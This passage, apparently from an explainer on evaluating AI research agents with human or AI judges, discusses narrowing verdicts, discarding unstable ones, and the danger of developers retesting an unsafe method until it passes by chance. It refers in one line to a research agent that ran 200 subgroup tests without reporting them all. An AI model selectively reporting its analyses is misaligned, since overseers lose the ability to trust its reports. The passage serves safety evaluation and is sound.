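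If judges handle questions about the run log well but do badly on whole reports, the developer can also use the method only to count the agent's analyses and leave the conclusion about earnings to economists. This makes the method less useful, and whoever uses the narrow verdict has to avoid treating it as approval of the whole report.

Sometimes the only safe response is to discard the verdict, for example if nobody can find a stable argument about the training programme's effect. The government could then pay for a new trial, with the analysis fixed in advance. For a company training its next model, the alternative may be a safer method that takes two to ten times as long. Irving told 80,000 Hours that companies might be able to use such a method during a temporary pause, but that it would be hard in a race.

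Developers will also be tempted to adjust the method and repeat the test until it passes. If an unsafe method has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Developers should therefore hold back some test cases while improving the method, and count every attempt, just as the research agent should have reported all 200 of its subgroup tests.
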